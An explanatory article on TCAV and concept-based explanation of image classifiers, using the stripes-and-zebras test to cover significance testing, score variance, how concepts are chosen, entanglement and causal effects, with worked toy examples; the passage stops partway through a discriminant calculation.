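# Explaining image classifiers with human-defined concepts: stripes, zebras and the choice of concepts to test

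## Testing whether a classifier uses stripes to recognise zebras

Concept-based explanation in machine-learning research describes what a trained model responds to in terms people already have words for, such as a colour, a texture or a kind of object. It is usually applied to image classifiers, programs that take a picture and output one label, called a class, from a fixed list. A classifier trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, has a class for zebras but none for stripes, and no label in its training data mentions stripes.

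A classifier that recognises zebras may have learned to depend on stripes, since they are an easy way to tell a zebra from a horse. It may also depend on the animal's outline, the dry grass around it, or some mixture of features that has no name. Any of these could produce a high success rate on zebra photographs. TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors, is the standard method for finding out whether the classifier uses stripes. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, with stripes and zebras as the leading example.

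### Why a map of important pixels leaves the question open

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The first layer takes the pixel values, and the last produces one number for each class, called the logit or class score. The class with the highest logit becomes the label. The numbers that an intermediate layer produces for an image are the image's activations at that layer. Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025), in *FastCAV*, count 100,352 activations at a late layer of ResNet-50, a widely used network. An image's activations can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with that many dimensions, so every image has a position, and images that the network processes alike lie near each other.

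The remaining term, the gradient, is a list of slopes, one for each number feeding into the zebra logit. Each slope is how fast the logit rises when that number goes up slightly and the others stay fixed. Analysts can compute the gradient with respect to the pixels or the activations at any layer.

The gradient of the logit with respect to the pixels gives a saliency map, a version of the photograph that highlights the pixels that most affect the logit. Suppose the map highlights the zebra's flank. That region contains stripes, but also the curve of the belly and the contrast between a pale animal and a dark background. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) notes that a saliency map can show "where" a model focused but not "what" it focused on. Each map also covers only one photograph, so to make a claim about zebras in general, somebody has to look through many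 maps and form an impression. Nor does the method let the analyst test stripes specifically.

Kim and colleagues tested how well people read such maps. They trained networks on pictures with captions written into them, worked out whether each network depended more on the picture or the caption, and showed saliency maps to 50 workers on a crowdsourcing site. The workers correctly identified which mattered more to the network 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were very confident in their wrong answers about as often as in their right ones. The experiment covered only two kinds of map, but it shows how easily viewers can assume a concept that the map doesn't show.

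### Turning striped pictures into a direction

To use TCAV, the analyst first collects a set of pictures that show the concept, such as striped fabric or striped walls, and a set of counterexamples, which in the simplest case are random photographs. The choice of counterexamples affects the result. The software library Captum implements TCAV, and its tutorial *TCAV Image* runs the zebra test with 120 striped pictures from Broden, a dataset of images annotated with textures, colours and objects. The tutorial takes its random photographs from ImageNet and keeps them separate from both the striped pictures and the zebra photographs. Small sets can be enough, and Kim and colleagues used 30 pictures per concept from a search engine for one test on dumbbells. Schmalwasser and colleagues recommend at least 60, after varying the number on three networks.

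The analyst then runs both piles through the network, stops at a chosen layer and records the activations. Every picture is now a point, and the next step is to fit a linear classifier to the points. This is a far simpler device than the network under study. It places a flat boundary (a line if there were two dimensions, a plane if there were three) so that the striped pictures fall on one side and the counterexamples on the other, as far as possible. For activations *a*, its rule has the form

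v · a + b > 0 means "striped",

where the dot stands for multiplying matching entries and adding up the results, and b is a constant that shifts the boundary. The list of weights v is the useful part. Geometrically it is the normal to the boundary, an arrow at right angles to it that points towards the striped side. Scaled to length one, it is the concept activation vector, or concept vector for short. Of all steps of a given length that one could take from a point, the step along v raises the linear classifier's "striped" value the most.

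The analyst can first test the boundary on pictures that were not used to fit it. If it sorts them no better than chance, the layer has no usable direction for stripes and there is little point in continuing. A boundary for stripes usually passes this test easily. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, Nicolson and colleagues measured accuracy above 96% at every layer they tested.

*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between encoding a concept and using it for a prediction. An accurate boundary is evidence that the network encodes stripes, but it doesn't show that the network uses them to recognise zebras. A layer may hold all the information needed to sort striped wallpaper from plain wallpaper while the later layers compute the zebra logit from something else, so evidence of use has to come from the zebra logit itself.

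### Counting the zebra photographs

Take a photograph x of a zebra, with activations a at the chosen layer, and write h(a) for the zebra logit that the remaining layers compute from them. Now move the activations a tiny distance ε along the concept vector and see whether the logit goes up or down. The rate of change is the directional derivative

S(x) = lim (ε → 0) [h(a + εv) − h(a)] / ε = ∇h(a) · v,

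where ∇h(a) is the gradient of the zebra logit with respect to the activations. Nobody has to take the step in practice, because multiplying the gradient by the concept vector gives the same number. Li, in *Detecting Concepts*, a textbook chapter on the method, offers a geometric reading. The gradient points in the direction that raises the zebra logit fastest, and S is positive exactly when that direction and the concept vector form an angle of less than 90 degrees.

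This gives one number per photograph. To get a statement about the class, Kim and colleagues count:

TCAV score = (number of zebra photographs with S > 0) / (number of zebra photographs).

The arithmetic is easier to follow in a toy example with two activations instead of a hundred thousand. In this example, the concept vector for stripes is v = (0.6, 0.8), which has length one, and the inputs are two zebra photographs.

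| Photograph | Gradient of the zebra logit | S | Above zero? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (2, −1) | 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × (−1) = 0.4 | yes |
| B | (0.5, −1) | 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.5 | no |

One of the two photographs has a positive S, so the score is 0.5. If the gradient for A were a hundred times larger, S would be 40 and the score would still be 0.5, because the score depends only on the sign of S, not its size. Kim and colleagues note this and add that a different measure could take the size into account.

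A TCAV score of 0.8 for stripes means that in 80% of the zebra photographs, a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra logit, though possibly by very little. It does not mean that stripes account for 80% of the decision. The network also does not necessarily depend more heavily on a concept that scores 1.0 than on one that scores 0.8.

The count is uninformative at the very end of a network. The gradient differs between photographs only because the later layers are non-linear. If no non-linear layer follows, every photograph has the same gradient and therefore the same S, so the score can only be 0 or 1. Nicolson and colleagues leave out such layers for this reason. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026), an audit of skin-cancer classifiers, describes the same behaviour in the last layers of two common networks.

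### Telling a concept from an arbitrary direction

Any two sets of pictures produce a concept vector, even two sets of random photographs, because a flat boundary can nearly always separate a hundred pictures in a hundred thousand dimensions. A vector made from random photographs is meaningless, but its TCAV score can still be high. At a last layer of the kind just described, its score must be 0 or 1. A single high score for "striped" is therefore weak evidence that the classifier uses stripes.

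Kim and colleagues deal with this by repeating the test, typically 500 times. Each time, they keep the striped pictures but draw a new set of random photographs, fit a new vector and compute a new score. If "striped" is a meaningful concept for the classifier, the scores should be consistent across runs. They check this with a two-sided t-test of the hypothesis that the true mean is 0.5, the value at which the concept raises the zebra logit as often as it lowers it. The test divides the distance between the observed mean and 0.5 by the standard error, which is the spread of the scores divided by the square root of the number of runs. A large ratio is unlikely to occur by chance. Because testing several hypotheses gives more chances of a fluke, they also apply a Bonferroni correction, which makes the threshold stricter by dividing the permitted error rate by the number of hypotheses. They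 use two hypotheses, so a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.025.

Passing this test shows that a concept's effect is consistent, but the effect may still be small. Suppose 500 scores have a mean of 0.53 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The standard error is then about 0.009, which puts the mean about 3.4 standard errors above 0.5. The concept passes, although the share of photographs it pushes upwards is barely above one half. The test also accounts only for chance variation in the random photographs. The striped pictures are the same in all 500 runs, so any peculiarity in that set affects every run.

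Meaningless vectors may not average exactly 0.5 in a given network, layer and class, so analysts now tend to measure their average. Nicolson and colleagues fit 30 vectors for the concept and compare them with vectors fitted to pairs of random piles, using Welch's t-test (which allows the two groups of scores to differ in spread) and a threshold of 0.01. They report that the random vectors' average is often close to 0.5, but they compare every other score with the measured average. The 2026 melanoma audit makes the same kind of comparison, with 20 runs on each side. It corrects across its seven concepts with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the concepts that pass. It also reports the effect size, the concept's mean score minus the random mean, so readers can see when a consistent difference is small.

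Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) point out in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that an analyst may get a TCAV score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next, and would draw opposite conclusions from the two. They prove that, under mild conditions, the variance of the concept vector is inversely proportional to the number of random photographs, so using ten times as many cuts it to a tenth. The TCAV score often doesn't stabilise in the same way. In their experiments with striped, zigzagged and dotted pictures on a ResNet-50, the variance of the score fell at first and then levelled off.

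Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this to discarding the size of S. For some photographs S is almost exactly zero, so a tiny change in the vector is enough to flip them from "no" to "yes". Using more random photographs makes these changes smaller but doesn't stop the flips. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend doing many runs with a modest number of photographs each and averaging the results. The variance of that average is inversely proportional to the number of runs.

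Schnoor and colleagues propose a different remedy. They would use all the photographs to estimate one vector well, and replace the yes-or-no count with a graded one. An S of zero would count as one half, an S one standard error above zero as 0.84, and only an S far above zero as nearly 1. Under the statistical model they assume, each value is the probability that the concept really increases the logit. A flatter version of the curve relating S to these values reproduces the average of the many-run method from a single vector, with no more variance. This seems the more natural remedy because it addresses the flips directly, but it dates from May 2026, and the published zebra results all use the yes-or-no count.

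### What the zebra test found

Kim and colleagues ran the zebra test on two Google networks then in wide use, GoogLeNet and Inception V3. They compared "striped" with two other textures, "dotted" and "zigzagged", using what they call relative concept vectors. The counterexamples for each texture are pictures of the other two textures instead of random photographs. They computed scores at layers throughout GoogLeNet and at the last three layers of Inception V3.

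The paper's bar charts show that, as common sense suggests, "striped" was the most important of the three textures for zebra wherever the vectors passed the significance test. Its influence appeared in the earlier layers of GoogLeNet. "Dotted" also had a high score at a layer called mixed4a. An analyst who had tested only that layer, and only once, would have reported that GoogLeNet recognises zebras by their dots. The vectors behind that score failed the significance test, so Kim and colleagues dropped them.

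They present this as the test successfully removing a spurious result. That is a fair reading, but it depends on everybody knowing that zebras have no dots. The test removes scores that are inconsistent from run to run, but it cannot remove a score that is consistent and misleading, and for a less familiar class nobody would be able to notice the error. There was also no independent measurement of what GoogLeNet does with stripes, so the test's answer could not be checked.

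A demonstration that accompanies the published code gave slightly different results. Li reports that it used one layer, 50 pictures in each pile, ten random piles and a threshold of 0.05, with no correction for multiple tests. (Li gives the network as Inception V3, but the layer, mixed4c, has a GoogLeNet name.) "Dotted" failed, while "striped" and "zigzagged" both passed. The network may respond to the way a zebra's stripes bend, or zigzag patterns may yield a vector close to the one for stripes because they are full of alternating dark and light bands. The scores alone are not enough to tell which. An analyst who had thought to test zigzags and dots but not stripes would have found a significant result for zigzags.

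Schmalwasser and colleagues repeated the zebra test in 2025 to validate FastCAV, a faster way of computing concept vectors. They again used GoogLeNet, with the concepts "polka-dotted", "striped" and "zigzagged". FastCAV averages the activations of the concept pictures, subtracts the average over both piles and scales the difference to length one, without fitting a boundary. In their timings, it was on average about 46 times faster than the established method. They ran the test with both kinds of vector, and "striped" influenced zebra with both. They also reproduced other pairings that Kim and colleagues had reported, such as "red" for fire engines. Since the network and the type of picture were the same as in the original, the replication is good evidence that the finding is repeatable but little evidence about other networks.

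The same study also compared concept vectors that differed only in the random photographs used to fit them. It used cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Averaged over many concepts and layers, the similarity for vectors from the established method was 0.34 in Inception V3 and 0.40 in ResNet-50. Two vectors for the same concept can therefore point in rather different directions, so a conclusion about the concept rests on what many of them have in common. FastCAV vectors agreed much better, at about 0.8, largely because the average of the concept pictures stays the same whichever random photographs the analyst draws.

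Results can also change with the layer. Nicolson and colleagues tested "striped" on several classes in a ResNet-50. At layer4.1, late in the network, the scores indicated that stripes increase the logits for tiger and for leopard, even though leopards have spots. At earlier layers they found no such sensitivity, although the boundary between striped and random pictures was just as accurate there. Full contradiction between layers was rare in their wider sample of ImageNet classes and concepts (about 2% of cases), but partial disagreement was not. They advise analysts to test several layers.

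### The claim that a high score supports

The zebra result means that, at certain layers of GoogLeNet and Inception V3, an extremely small step in the direction that separates one set of striped pictures from one set of counterexamples raises the zebra logit in a share of zebra photographs that differs reliably from one half. Changing the layer or either set of pictures makes it a different test. S is also only the slope at the point where the photograph already is. Taking the stripes off a zebra would be a very large step, and a slope is a poor guide to what happens that far away. The score therefore doesn't show whether the label would change if the stripes disappeared and all else stayed fixed, which is the causal effect of the concept. Nor does it show whether a patch of zebra hide with no animal around it would be enough for the label. Both questions require experiments that alter the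 image.

"The network recognises zebras by their stripes" is a stronger claim, and it is hard to test on photographs of zebras because nearly all of them contain stripes. The count therefore covers images that are already as striped as a zebra gets, and S measures whether adding more stripes would raise the logit. If a network depended entirely on stripes, its logit could in principle have already levelled off on these images, giving a slope near zero.

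In photographs of zebras, stripes appear together with an upright mane, a horse's body and very often savanna. A direction in the activations that responds partly to any of these will tend to score high for zebra, whatever the analyst has called it. Schmalwasser and colleagues found a likely case of this problem in their tests on ladybirds. "Polka-dotted" scored high for the class, as expected, but in the later layers so did "striped". The only explanation they could suggest was the blades of grass in many of the photographs. The error was easy to notice because ladybirds have no stripes. A high score for "striped" is expected for zebras, so the score alone would not show whether the direction was responding to the stripes or to something else in the photographs.

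## How analysts choose the concepts to test

The researchers came up with the grass in the ladybird photographs as an explanation after seeing the scores. TCAV can score "grass" as easily as "striped", but only if someone has chosen to test it. Before computing any scores, an analyst has to decide which concepts to test, which pictures define each one, and which pictures or rival concepts to compare them with. These choices vary widely across published studies and often depend on what is readily available.

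### Collections that come with labels

The easiest way to get concepts is to use a collection of images that people have already labelled with them. Researchers use Broden most, according to *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022). It combines four older datasets and has labels for more than 1,190 concepts, including parts of objects and whole scenes. CUB, a set of bird photographs, has labels for 312 attributes, such as blue wings or a spotted head.

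Ramaswamy and colleagues observe that the choice of probe dataset has depended almost entirely on which datasets have concept labels. They base this on their reading of the field rather than a count, but it is plausible because few people would label a thousand concepts to study one classifier. The available labels therefore determine which concepts analysts test. For example, testing stripes takes almost no extra work because stripes are already labeled, but an analyst who wants to test upright manes has to wait until somebody labels them. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset whose images resemble the classifier's training images, because the same network can yield very different explanations with different probe datasets.

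They also advise analysts to use only concepts that are easy to learn. They trained linear probes for Broden's concepts and compared their precision with that of a scene classifier on its own classes. The concepts were mostly harder to recognise than the scenes. For example, one explanation of "bathroom" used toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, all of which were harder to recognise than a bathroom. If a network recognises bathrooms more reliably than toilets, it is doubtful that it recognises bathrooms by detecting toilets. The comparison is slightly inexact, because the probes used activations from a network trained on ImageNet, whereas the classifier under study was trained on photographs of scenes.

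### Hunches and suspicions

An analyst with a specific question doesn't need the labelled collections. Kim and colleagues tested "arms" for the class dumbbell because Google researchers had earlier generated a picture of what most strongly activated a network's dumbbell unit, and it showed an arm holding the weight. Using 30 search-engine pictures per concept, they measured each concept's importance with TCAV and found that "arms" mattered more to the class than the other concepts they tested.

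Analysts chose other concepts because they suspected bias. Stock and Cisse had reported in 2017 that classifiers associated ping-pong balls with people of a particular race. Kim and colleagues compared the concepts "Latino", "East Asian", "African" and "Caucasian" and confirmed the association, which was stronger towards the final layers. They also found the concept "female" highly relevant to the class apron. Neither race nor gender was a label in the networks' training data. However, the results don't separate the effect of the person from that of the setting. Pictures of women, for example, may also differ from the counterexamples in clothing and background, and the vector can pick up any of these differences.

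These examples give good reasons to let the analyst choose. An auditor who asks about gender needs an answer about gender, even if twenty other concepts would score higher. She can state her hypothesis in her own terms and test it on a finished network without retraining it, and Kim and colleagues aimed for both. A hypothesis she writes down before the test can also fail, which is a stricter standard than finding a pattern in the results afterwards. But she learns nothing about a concept she didn't think of, such as a kitchen behind the apron. Methods that extract concepts from the network depend less on her imagination, but then somebody has to work out what the extracted concepts are.

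### Borrowing a profession's vocabulary

For specialised classes, practitioners have often already agreed on the relevant concepts. In *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models*, Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026) explain pictures of bees with concepts and rules that experts wrote. For instance, a green metallic sweat bee has a green head and thorax and pollen on its hind legs, but no fuzzy body or dense hair on the hind legs. TCAV tests one direction at a time, so it could test each of these concepts but not the rule that combines them. Mirhaji and colleagues note that the rule their system selects does not reconstruct the classifier's internal decision process. People in the field can understand an explanation that uses expert vocabulary, but the classifier may have learned something else.

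Medicine has many vocabularies from which analysts can draw concepts. For *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection* (2025), a radiologist marked the informative phrases in a sample of chest X-ray reports and grouped them into 17 concepts, including "nodule" and "enlarged heart". *Beyond Explanation* (2026) uses 34 concepts for ultrasound images, taken from clinical records and refined with specialists. Someone still has to label images for each concept. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review, treats this work as necessary for explanations that clinicians can check directly.

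### Lists written by a language model

A language model can produce a list of concepts for any set of classes in minutes. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) sets out a procedure for this that many later papers copy. A concept bottleneck model is a network with a layer in which each unit stands for one named concept, and its final layer computes the class from those units alone. Most of the research on machine-written lists concerns these models, because they need a full list of concepts before they can be built. An analyst could use the same lists as candidates for TCAV, but would need pictures for every entry.

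For each class, Oikarinen and colleagues asked GPT-3 separately for the most important features for recognising it, the things most commonly seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. For "goldfish", the features included a bright orange colour, a small round body and a long flowing tail. They made each request twice and pooled the answers. For zebras, the request for surroundings would presumably produce grassland, a concept missing from the original zebra test, which used three textures.

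The pooled list is long and untidy, so they filter it in five steps. Several steps use CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, which can rate how well a phrase fits a picture. The table shows how these steps change the list for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes such as cat, truck and automobile.

| Step | Rule | Example of a dropped concept | Concepts left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
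| Start | | | 177 |
| 1 | Drop phrases longer than 30 characters | "feline features (e.g., whiskers, ears)" | 174 |
| 2 | Drop phrases with a similarity above 0.85 to any class name | "a car" (automobile) | 164 |
| 3 | Drop phrases with a similarity above 0.9 to one already on the list | "a street" (a road) | 154 |
| 4 | Drop phrases that CLIP matches only weakly to the training images | "long legs" | 147 |
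| 5 | Drop phrases that the trained concept layer represents poorly | "a wheel" | 142 |

The second rule matters most for the content of the explanation, because without it the list would allow explanations such as "this is a cat because it is a cat". When Oikarinen and colleagues trained a model without any filters, the three largest weights for automobile were for "cars", "car" and "a car". With the filters, the largest weights were for four wheels and a steering wheel.

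The rule also removes some phrases that could have been informative, such as "truck driver" for being too close to "truck" and "animal" for being too close to "dog". It compares each phrase with every class name, so a longer list of classes rules out more concepts. ImageNet has a class for car wheels, so "a car wheel" could not be used to explain any of its vehicle classes. The fourth rule also removed a plausible concept, "legs", from a list for classes that include deer and horses, probably because CLIP works poorly on such small photographs.

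Analysts can't judge the filters or the list of concepts by the model's accuracy. The CIFAR-10 model was right 86.26% of the time with all the filters and 86.56% without them. When Oikarinen and colleagues generated a new list for ImageNet, accuracy barely changed (71.89% against 71.95%), but the concepts and weights behind individual decisions could differ considerably.

Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, give a reason for this. In many such models, one linear layer turns the activations f(x) into concept values, and another turns those values into class scores. Two linear layers in a row are equivalent to one:

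W₂(W₁ f(x)) = (W₂W₁) f(x) = W f(x).

The model can therefore reach similar class scores whatever its concepts are called. Tapli and colleagues replaced the concepts with random strings of letters, and then with terms from Roman law, and still got more than 85% accuracy on a hundred ImageNet classes. They insert a non-linear step between the layers so that the choice of concepts affects the accuracy.

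They also propose scoring a list of concepts before any training. A model like CLIP rates how well each concept fits an image. They convert the ratings into shares p that add up to 1 and compute the entropy, −Σ p log p. With four concepts, equal shares give an entropy of 1.39, while shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give about 0.17. They prefer low entropy because it means that a few concepts stand out. A list of class names would presumably have very low entropy, so this score can't replace the rule against class names.

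Much recent work keeps the 2023 filters and changes the details:

- *Zero-shot Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) makes the class-name rule optional. Its concept bank is so large that it compares each phrase only with its 64 nearest neighbours.
- *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) uses GPT-4 to write separate lists for broad and narrow classes.
- *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that filtering cuts the lists for CIFAR-100, a dataset with a hundred classes, from about 26 concepts per class to 17.

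Other methods handle class names differently. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) drops any phrase that contains a class name. It would drop "zebra stripes" and keep "black and white stripes", but it would also keep "a car" for the class automobile. *Language in a Bottle* (2022) replaces the class name with a broader category, so "leaves of the orange dahlia" becomes "leaves of the flower".

Most of these lists are based on the class name alone, not on any images. Such a list is likely to contain what people write about zebras, which may differ from what a classifier has learned from photographs of them. In *Caption Bottleneck Models*, Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) start from the images instead. A vision-language model writes several captions for each image, and a program replaces class names and broader category names with a neutral phrase such as "the object". The researchers then train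 a text classifier to predict the class from the captions alone, and find the concepts by deleting phrases from the captions and recording how far the class score falls. These concepts come from captions of the actual images, but they explain the new text classifier, so an analyst studying an existing image classifier could use them only as suggestions.

Oikarinen and colleagues thought that automatic lists might work best in collaboration with a human expert, and for medical datasets they preferred methods that use labelled concepts. But *Stable Vision Concept Transformers for Medical Diagnosis* (2025) used GPT-3 instead of experts to write the concept lists for medical images.

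### The pictures behind a name

A TCAV score depends on the pictures used to define a concept, not on its name, and those pictures may have more in common than the name suggests. Nicolson and colleagues found that the vector for "sidewalk" in a ResNet-50 was most similar to those for "bicycle", "road" and "hedge". Many of the pictures that define "hedge" show a hedge beside a road or path, which would explain its similarity to "sidewalk".

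Kim and colleagues suggest checking a concept vector by sorting unrelated pictures according to their similarity to it. When they sorted pictures of stripes with a vector for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, evidently because the vector encoded suits or ties. Sorting won't reveal every unintended association, but it takes little effort and needs no further labels.

### Stripes compared with what?

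The vectors for "striped" and "meshed" may both partly represent "covered in a regular pattern" when the counterexamples are random photographs. Relative TCAV, the variant that Kim and colleagues used for zebras, avoids this by using the competing concepts as counterexamples. If the counterexamples for stripes are dots and meshes, a regular pattern no longer helps to separate the examples from the counterexamples, so the vector has to capture what distinguishes stripes from the other two.

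The result then depends on the rival concepts. The table shows how much in a small example using the FastCAV recipe, in which a concept's direction is the average activations for its pictures minus the average for all the pictures. The sets are the same size, and the zebra photograph is photograph A from the earlier example, with gradient (2, −1). The table omits the scaling of each direction to length one because it doesn't change the sign of S.

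| Concept | Average activations | S with three concepts | S with four concepts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Striped | (3, 1) | 3 | −1 |
| Dotted | (1, 2) | −2 | −6 |
| Zigzagged | (2, 3) | −1 | −5 |
| Horse-shaped | (10, 2) | not entered | 12 |

Among the three textures, only "striped" raises the zebra logit. When the analyst adds pictures of horse-shaped animals, S for "striped" turns negative, although the network, the zebra photograph and the striped pictures have not changed. The numbers are deliberately extreme, but adding any new concept changes the average and therefore every direction.

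In both columns the values of S add up to zero, as they always do with this recipe and sets of equal size. So for every photograph, at least one concept must raise the logit unless none has any effect, even if the concepts have nothing to do with the class. With a fitted boundary, the sum need not be exactly zero. But when only two concepts are compared, the vector for one is the reverse of the other's, so if one concept raises the logit, the other lowers it.

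In the original zebra test, stripes were "most important" only in comparison with dots and zigzags. The test did not include horse shape, the mane or grassland, any of which could matter more to the network than stripes do. Other tests by Kim and colleagues compared equally narrow sets of concepts. For the class suit, they compared a bolo tie, a Windsor tie and a bow tie, so the top-ranked concept had to be a tie, however much the network depended on lapels. In *ConceptExplainer*, Huang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) make a more revealing comparison for tigers by asking whether the stripes or the bushy background has more influence.

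TCAV scores also don't show how much of a classifier's output the tested concepts leave unexplained, so an analyst can't tell from them when the list is too short. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Neural Networks Semantically and Quantitatively*, approximate a classifier's score by a weighted sum of the outputs of chosen concept detectors. The difference between the score and the sum is the part that those concepts can't explain.

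### Checks that published studies leave out

Analysts can look for entanglement by computing the cosine similarity between their concept vectors. A high value for "striped" and "grassland", for example, would suggest that a score for one may partly reflect the other. Nicolson and colleagues reviewed papers that use concept vectors in medical imaging and on well-known image datasets, and found that almost none had checked for entanglement, for disagreement between layers or for dependence on a concept's position in the image. The only precaution any researchers had taken was to fit vectors at several layers. Nicolson and colleagues name nine papers from 2020 to 2023, on subjects from skin cancer to chess, that could have benefited from a check for entanglement, including the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues. These are examples, so they don't show how common the omission is now.

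Nicolson and colleagues ran the check on a melanoma classifier, using concepts that dermatologists had labelled. With random skin images as counterexamples, the boundaries for the medical concepts were only 50 to 65% accurate. Using images that lacked the concept raised accuracy to between 60 and 75%, but then vectors with opposite meanings, such as "regular vascular structures" and "irregular vascular structures", were often the most similar pairs. They suspect this happened because the two concepts shared their counterexamples, and they concluded that neither set of vectors could give meaningful scores. Yet the scores had looked reasonable, with irregular structures scoring high for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect.

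## What a concept score can prove when concepts occur together

Misleading scores like the melanoma classifier's are hard to spot, partly because a claim such as "grass matters for zebra" can mean different things, none of which guarantees the others. It may mean that a layer holds enough information about grass for a linear probe to tell pictures with grass from pictures without it. It may mean that grass and zebras appear together in the photographs. Or it may mean that removing only the grass would change the zebra logit.

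A probe's accuracy is not enough even to show that a layer holds the concept. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) fitted linear probes for 148 kinds of object, such as horses, to a late layer of a ResNet-50. For each object, they then collected pictures without the object that its probe had accepted, and fitted a second probe to separate these mistakes from ordinary pictures without the object. The second probes were never trained on pictures of their objects, yet they sorted new pictures correctly 74% of the time, compared with 81% for the original probes and 50% for guessing.

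The two vectors for each object also had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the vectors for "sink" and "toilet". Some of that similarity follows from the design, because the second probe learned from the first one's errors. The accuracy is stronger evidence, and it suggests that a horse's usual surroundings are nearly enough for a probe to classify an image as containing one.

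### Finding grass and adding grass

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, give the claim about the output an exact form. For an image I, a classifier output f(I) and a concept C that is either present (1) or absent (0), the causal effect of the concept is

E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)].

E stands for the average over images. The do-operator comes from Judea Pearl's work on causal inference and means that someone sets the concept instead of selecting images that happen to have it. The formula therefore compares the same scenes with and without grass. Without "do", it would compare photographs that contain grass with photographs that don't, and the ones with grass would include more zebras.

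Goyal and colleagues illustrate the difference with street photographs in which cars and bicycles have a correlation of 0.8. Suppose a classifier has learned to recognise bicycles without relying on cars. Editing the cars out of a photograph would hardly change the classifier's bicycle output, so the causal effect of cars is about zero. But cars could still appear as a reason for the label in an explanation based on correlation.

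The definition assumes that one concept can change while all the others stay fixed. Goyal and colleagues note that this may fail when concepts exclude each other. If a zebra's coat loses its stripes, it must become plain white, plain brown or something else, so "striped" cannot change alone if "plain" is also one of the concepts. Painting the coat white may also lower the zebra logit by a different amount than painting it brown, so the effect of stripes has no single value until we specify what replaces them. Producing such images from real photographs is a separate problem.

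### A grass vector that contains stripes

A small example shows how TCAV can give the highest possible score to a concept with no effect. Suppose a layer has only two features. The stripe feature s is 1 when a picture contains stripes and 0 when it doesn't, and the grass feature g does the same for grass. The later layers compute the zebra logit as 2s. Adding grass to a picture leaves s unchanged, so the causal effect of grass is zero, while the effect of stripes is 2. (This assumes that blades of grass do not themselves set off the stripe feature. If they did, grass would have a real effect.)

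An analyst who suspects that the network relies on grass collects grass pictures and counterexamples without grass. Many of the grass pictures come from safaris, so 90% of them contain stripes, compared with 10% of the counterexamples. The average activations (s, g) are then (0.9, 1) for the grass pictures and (0.1, 0) for the counterexamples. Subtracting one average from the other gives the grass vector

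(0.9, 1) − (0.1, 0) = (0.8, 1),

which is (0.62, 0.78) at length one. The gradient of the zebra logit is (2, 0) for every image, so the directional derivative S is 2 × 0.62, or 1.25 before rounding. It is positive for every zebra photograph, and the TCAV score for grass is 1.0.

The derivative is correct, since a step along (0.62, 0.78) does raise the zebra logit. But the step also increases the stripe feature, so it is a mistake to call that direction "grass". Comparing outputs would lead to the same mistake. The average logit is 1.8 for the grass pictures and 0.2 for the counterexamples, although adding grass to any of these pictures would not change its logit.

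If stripes appear in a fraction p of the grass pictures and a fraction q of the counterexamples, the vector is (p − q, 1) before scaling. S therefore has the same sign as p − q, however small the difference.

| Stripes in grass pictures | Stripes in counterexamples | Grass vector at length one | S | TCAV score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 10% | (0.62, 0.78) | 1.25 | 1.0 |
| 55% | 45% | (0.10, 1.00) | 0.20 | 1.0 |
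| 50% | 50% | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| 45% | 55% | (−0.10, 1.00) | −0.20 | 0 |

Between the top two rows, S falls to less than a sixth of its value, but the TCAV score does not change. With perfect balance, the derivative is correctly zero, but the score is also 0, the same as for a concept that lowers the logit in every photograph. Real sets of pictures rarely balance exactly, so a chance surplus of stripes on one side would determine whether the score is 0 or 1.

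The usual safeguards don't help much with the 55% case. If an analyst keeps 100 grass pictures, 55 of them striped, and draws 100 new counterexamples for each run, about 97% of the runs give a score of 1.0, so grass easily passes the significance test. The graded count that Schnoor and colleagues propose does little better, because more pictures make the sign of S more certain. With 100 pictures in each pile, the graded score would be about 0.92, and with 1,000 it would be almost 1. Reporting the average size of S would separate the 90% case from the 55% case, but both values would be wrong, since the effect of grass is zero in both.

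The score would still be perfect if the logit were a curve rather than a straight line. S is positive for every photograph as long as the logit depends only on s and always rises with it, and the grass pictures contain more stripes than the counterexamples. Goyal and colleagues found an error of this kind in a real network trained on pictures of coloured bars.

### What a fitted boundary does with the same pictures

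Analysts fit a boundary more often than they subtract averages, and a boundary can do better here. The grass feature is always 1 or 0, so a boundary halfway between those values sorts every picture correctly without using stripes. Tilting the boundary towards stripes would bring it closer to the exceptions, such as grass pictures without stripes. A max-margin classifier keeps the boundary as far as possible from the nearest pictures, so it gives the vector (0, 1), and S is zero.

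Features in real networks are noisier than this. Suppose g still averages 1 for grass pictures and 0 for counterexamples, but varies within each pile with a variance of 0.25. The stripe feature has a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 within each pile. The linear discriminant, a standard classifier for such data, divides each feature's difference in averages by its variance, provided that the features vary independently within the piles:

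(0.8 / 0.09, 1 / 0.25) = (8.9, 4).

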